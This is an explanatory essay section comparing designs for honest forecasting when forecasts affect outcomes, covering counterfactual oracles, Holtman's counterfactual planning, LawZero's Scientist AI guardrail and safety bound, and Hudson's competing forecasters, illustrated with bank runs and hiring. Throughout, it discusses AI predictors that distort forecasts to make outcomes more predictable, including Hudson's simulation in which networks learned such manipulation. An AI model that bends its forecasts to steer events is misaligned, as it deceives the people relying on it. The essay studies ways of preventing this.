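Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, which contains two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer only in the copy that represents the actual world. The oracle's reward depends on its answer and on the other copy, which the answer cannot affect. No path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

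The equation behind Armstrong and O'Rorke's scheme gives the same result, but a twin network describes what would have happened to one particular bank if its depositors had not read the forecast. Nobody can observe that outcome, so it has to be calculated. Erased episodes show only what happens on average to other banks, which the random draw makes comparable.

The diagram also treats the system as an agent that maximises the reward shown. Everitt and colleagues call this reward "a kind of fiction" for a system that has finished training, since it no longer receives reward but may still act as if it did. They consider the fiction useful for predicting behaviour, but it can't show whether training will produce a system that behaves this way.

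### Erasing the answer only inside a model

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman proposes an oracle whose answers are erased only in its own model of the world.

1. The oracle keeps a record of past situations, the answers it displayed and what happened next.
2. A learning system uses the record to build a model that predicts the next situation from the current one and from what is on the screen.
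3. The oracle runs this model forward with a blank screen in place of its answer.
4. It finds the answer that best matches the simulated outcome and displays it on the real screen.

The people in the simulation see a blank screen whatever the oracle answers, so the answer can't affect the outcome used to score it. Real people can read every answer. If the model is accurate about the bank, this oracle reports 0.2, as Alice's does.

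The second step is now the difficult one. The real screen always shows an answer, so the model has to predict what happens when the screen is blank, which it has never observed. Holtman points this out and describes real erasures as a form of exploration, in which a learning system tries random actions to discover their effects. He also suggests a source of evidence that requires no erasures. When people asked about something else, such as the harvest, the screen showed depositors nothing about the bank, so those occasions may show how depositors behave without a forecast.

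This works only if people choose their questions for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In the earlier example, without a forecast, 40% of banks with rumours fail and 10% of the others do. If Alice asks about every bank with rumours and no others, the banks without forecasts have a failure rate of 10%. A model that can't detect the rumours would predict a 10% risk for a bank whose risk is 40%. A model that can detect them has no training examples of banks with rumours and no forecast, so it has to extrapolate. Random erasures would include such banks.

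The learning system could also bring back the incentive to distort answers. Alice's oracle had a reason to distort its first forecast when it was rewarded for a second, private forecast of what would happen after depositors read the first. Holtman's model must also predict what happens after people read its answers. If developers keep whichever model makes the most accurate predictions, they may favour one whose answers make depositors easier to predict. Erasing the answer in the simulation doesn't prevent this, so the developers also need a safe way to train the model.

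### Asking what each possible answer would cause

LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, a system meant to predict the world without preferring any outcome. In March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published an overview, *The Scientist AI*. The system's generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and its estimator assigns them probabilities.

For forecasts that influence events, the overview draws on Armstrong and O'Rorke's work. During training, developers would ask the estimator how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. For the bank, the correct answer is 0.1 + 0.8q. Each question fixes q, so the estimator can't improve its score by choosing a forecast that makes the bank more predictable. But Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem".

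Bengio and colleagues give a more formal version of the design. They treat a published answer as an intervention, so the system has to imagine somebody setting the answer from outside. Suppose regulators have published forecasts of 0.9 only for banks with terrible accounts. Most of those banks failed, but largely because of their accounts. Under the intervention, the system considers what would happen if a regulator published 0.9 for this bank, with its accounts as they are. Imagining this can change the system's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

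Publishing nothing is also a possible intervention, so the Scientist AI should be able to answer the counterfactual oracle's question, among many others. For the bank, it should estimate a risk of 0.2 if it publishes nothing, 0.26 if it publishes 0.2, and 0.5 if it publishes 0.5.

A separate program, which LawZero calls the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a self-consistent forecast, so it would choose 0.5 for the bank. If there are several, Bengio and colleagues let it choose the one with the lowest risk of harm, as long as people can audit the rule. This safety rule gives the scaffold a goal, but people have chosen that goal and can inspect it. The earlier March overview instead suggests choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast about the future. In the curved bank run, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, the safety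 rule would select 0.1, while the March rule would probably select 0.6.

If no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. This works badly in the Covid-19 case where policy makers order distancing only if the forecast exceeds one half. A forecast of exactly 0.5 differs from the resulting probability by 0.5, and every other forecast differs by more. The scaffold would therefore publish 0.5, and the policy makers would not order distancing. The wave would then come, although publishing the counterfactual forecast of 1 would have prevented it.

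Before the system publishes an answer, a guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm if the answer is published and if it is not. If publishing would raise the odds too much, the system publishes nothing. Suppose the harm is the bank's failure. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block it. The depositors would not see the forecast, and the risk of failure would stay at 0.2.

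The guardrail depends on an accurate estimate of what happens when the system publishes nothing. The Scientist AI sometimes publishes nothing, so unlike Holtman's oracle it will have some record of such cases. But it withholds the forecasts it classifies as dangerous, so these cases aren't a random sample. Alice creates the same bias when she always exempts urgent questions from erasure.

Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding or selecting predictors for the effects of their published answers. This ban would remove the incentive that Holtman's learning system might create. Developers also set the data in advance. If they later observe such effects, they may add them to a future predictor's data, but only as ordinary facts about the world.

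The predictor must still learn about answers that nobody has published. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future, which would let the predictor apply what it has learned about people's reactions elsewhere. They also suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the data. This brings back sampling in a limited form. It tests how well the predictor models influence in general, but the predictor would still have to extrapolate to how depositors would react in a real banking crisis.

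### LawZero's safety bound

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with always publishing nothing.

At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised predictors with about the same training error. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is never more than one in a billion and training can multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be an uninformative 100%.

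The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

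They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But in a real network, one flaw could cause thousands of errors. For example, a predictor that fails to recognise emotional manipulation might approve all 10,000 messages.

They expect the multiplying factor to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. But training could favour dangerous predictors by accident, and the theorem assumes a limit on this instead of deriving one. The wider safety argument also depends on unbiased starting assumptions and data, and on a guardrail that would keep even an ideal predictor within the limit on harm.

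The bound covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it largely excludes a bank run started by one bad forecast. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and attacks through hostile questions. They leave the interaction of several predictors to future work, although two counterfactual oracles with separate draws were enough to raise the bank's forecast from 0.2 to about 0.49.

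The theorem is also limited in unseen cases because it measures danger by the beliefs of an ideal predictor trained on the available data, not by what would actually happen. If the data contain little information about how depositors react to forecasts, that predictor may misjudge a run, and the theorem will still hold.

In practice, researchers can't calculate either number in the bound directly, but they could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. It would be encouraging if the search found none, but Bengio and colleagues accept that this wouldn't prove the claim.

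### Paying for a recommendation

A manager who only wants to hire the better developer doesn't need an honest forecast for both. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) ask the expert only for the best action and its expected utility, which is the average value of its results to the decision maker. In Hudson's summary, the expert chooses the action and receives a reward proportional to the resulting utility.

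Suppose finishing on time is worth $1 million to the manager, who offers the expert 1% of the value achieved. The expert expects to earn $7,000 if the manager hires A and $8,000 if the manager hires B, so it recommends B. To also get an honest estimate of the value, the manager can adapt the earlier payment for a single expert to 2qu − q², where q is the expert's estimate and u is the value achieved, both in millions of dollars.

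The manager never has to hire the worse developer on purpose, but learns nothing reliable about the other one. The manager also has to put a value on every possible result. Hudson notes that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the result changes what the decision maker values or their ability to report it honestly. If the adviser is an AI system, the payment also gives it a stake in what happens, which the designers of oracles were trying to avoid.

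An expert may also have a stake in the decision, which Boutilier's compensation is meant to offset. If developer A's friend again offers the expert 0.014 for getting A hired, the manager could pay the expert the same amount when B gets the job. But the manager has to know about the friend's offer, and the expert has a reason to exaggerate it. Compensation also doesn't test the forecast for the developer who isn't hired, so it can't replace the random draw.

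### Experts who can't predict the decision

A 2021 paper on creditworthiness replaces the random draw with the experts' uncertainty about each other's reports. An expert who doesn't know what the others will report can't be sure which borrowers the lender will approve, even if the lender follows a fixed rule.

For example, several experts submit sealed forecasts of the probability that a borrower will repay. For each expert, the lender uses the others' forecasts to calculate a threshold t, and approves the loan if the expert's forecast q is above t. The expert then receives 1 − t if the borrower repays and loses t if the borrower defaults. If the lender rejects the loan, the expert receives nothing.

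An expert who believes that the borrower will repay with probability p expects p − t from an approved loan, and therefore wants the lender to approve it only if p is above t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the expected payment is

pq − q²/2 = p²/2 − (q − p)²/2,

which is highest when q = p. The expert has a strict reason to be honest although the lender never approves a loan at random.

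This doesn't contradict Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues, which requires honesty even from experts who know how the market will close. If the expert in this example knows the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.7 and believes the borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, every forecast above 0.7 earns the same. The expert also must not learn anything new about the borrower from the threshold. Otherwise the expert would have to consider what an approval implies about the other experts' information.

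The lender gets honest opinions about rejected borrowers but never finds out whether they would have repaid. If all the experts are wrong about some group of borrowers and the lender always rejects that group, the lender can't discover the mistake from repayment records.

### Forecasters who compete

Hudson wants honest forecasts without requiring the decision maker to put a value on every outcome, so the scoring rule must treat all outcomes alike. A single forecaster then has an incentive to favour predictable actions. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, the first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects to score −0.69 if the decision maker takes the first action and −0.56 if the decision maker takes the second. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming that the first action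 has only a 20% chance, so that the decision maker takes the second.

Hudson's solution is to consult at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. If the decision maker takes a more predictable action, all the forecasters' scores rise together and none of them gains.

Suppose two forecasters know that developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B has an 80% chance. The manager uses the more favourable forecast for each developer and hires the one with the higher chance. The table shows the expected payments under the quadratic score.

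| Reports for A and B | Developer hired | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 70% and 80% | B | 0 | 0 |
| First says 70% and 69%, second is honest | B | −0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| Both say 70% and 69% | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says 85% and 80%, second is honest | A | −0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The third row isn't stable, even though it is the most tempting case for the forecasters. Either of them could gain 0.0121 by correcting the forecast for B, which would get B hired.

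Hudson proves that this works in general if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report), the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only payments that add up to zero can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such an incentive is very unlikely to arise by accident.

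The forecasts for other actions are less reliable. In the example, both forecasters could report anything from 60% to just under 80% for A, and neither would gain by changing its report. If one reported less than 60%, the other could report slightly more than 80%, get A hired and profit from its rival's larger error. This threat limits the error in the forecast for A but doesn't eliminate it.

The manager could get exact forecasts for both developers by hiring a developer the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. A forecaster who lied about B would create a disagreement, so the manager would hire B and discover the lie. If all the forecasters know the truth, nobody disagrees and the manager hires the better developer. But if they make even tiny errors, they will disagree about almost every option, and the manager's choice will depend little on who is better.

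The assumption that forecasters share the same information also matters for the other rule. Suppose the second forecaster believes that A has only a 50% chance. If the first forecaster knows this, it can claim slightly more than 80% for A. The manager then hires A, and the first forecaster gains about 0.03 because its error is smaller than its rival's. The first forecaster therefore again has an incentive to steer the manager towards the action where somebody else is most wrong.

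Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Neural networks predicted the outcomes, and the training deliberately let them learn how their predictions affected the decision. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions taken but much less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than just removing the incentive to manipulate.

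These results are encouraging for cases where forecasters have somewhat different information. However, the simulated decision maker chose actions at random, with better actions more likely, so the networks still got evidence about actions that looked worse. A robustness check limited the choice to actions of above-average promise and found no major change, but that still left several actions to choose from. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a manager who always hires the favourite.

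Competition also gives a different answer from erasure when the forecast itself changes the outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict the bank's failure, and depositors react to the average of their forecasts, q₁ and q₂. With the bank's usual reaction, the first forecaster's expected payment is

0.2 · [q₁(1 − q₁) − q₂(1 − q₂)].

This is highest at q₁ = 0.5, whatever the rival reports. Neither forecaster gains by starting a run, because a more predictable bank helps both equally. But they report the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 rather than the 0.2 that Alice wants.

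Hudson avoids this by asking for a separate forecast for each action, which works only if the actions describe everything the forecasts could influence. If a regulator asks what would happen "with a deposit guarantee" but doesn't give the amount, the forecast could still affect it. The regulator might therefore need a very long list of precise actions, but Hudson shows that forecasters can compare one half of the list with the other, then divide the better half again, and so on. A list of a million actions would need about 20 comparisons.

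### What would reveal a wrong answer?

An erased episode can prove a forecast wrong because the unread case actually happens. Without such episodes, something else has to reveal the mistake.

| Design | What it gives up or assumes | What could reveal an error about the unseen case |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman's oracle | Relies on a model's extrapolation | Occasional real blank screens, chosen at random |
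| Scientist AI | Relies on a causal model and neutral training | Contradictions between its estimates, or experiments |
| Recommendation with expected utility | Forecasts for the other actions | Trying another action |
| Experts uncertain about each other | Experts can't predict the decision | Approving some loans that the rule would reject |
| Hudson's competing forecasters | Shared information and exact forecasts for untaken actions | A rival who knows better and gets the action taken |

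A contradiction between the Scientist AI's estimates shows that at least one of them is wrong. For example, it might estimate that a forecast of 0.9 would certainly cause a run, that a run would certainly ruin the bank, and that the bank would probably survive the forecast. But estimates can be consistent and still misjudge how depositors would react. Heitzig's set-valued answers have the same weakness, because they depend on estimated reactions to forecasts that nobody publishes.

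A rival forecaster helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Two copies of one network, trained on the same data, would probably share most of their errors. If both estimate A's chance at 40% when the true figure is 90%, the manager will keep hiring B and neither copy will lose anything.

A model could still greatly reduce sampling, because checking a forecast takes fewer observations than learning it from nothing. Suppose a model predicts that unread banks fail 20% of the time, but the true rate is 26%. About 370 randomly erased episodes would give Alice an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct model. If the true rate were 40%, about 36 would be enough. She could also use these episodes to choose between models without rewarding any of them for influencing depositors.

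Such a check covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. A model that predicts depositors' behavior accurately in normal times but not in a panic would pass, unless some of the erased episodes happened during a panic.
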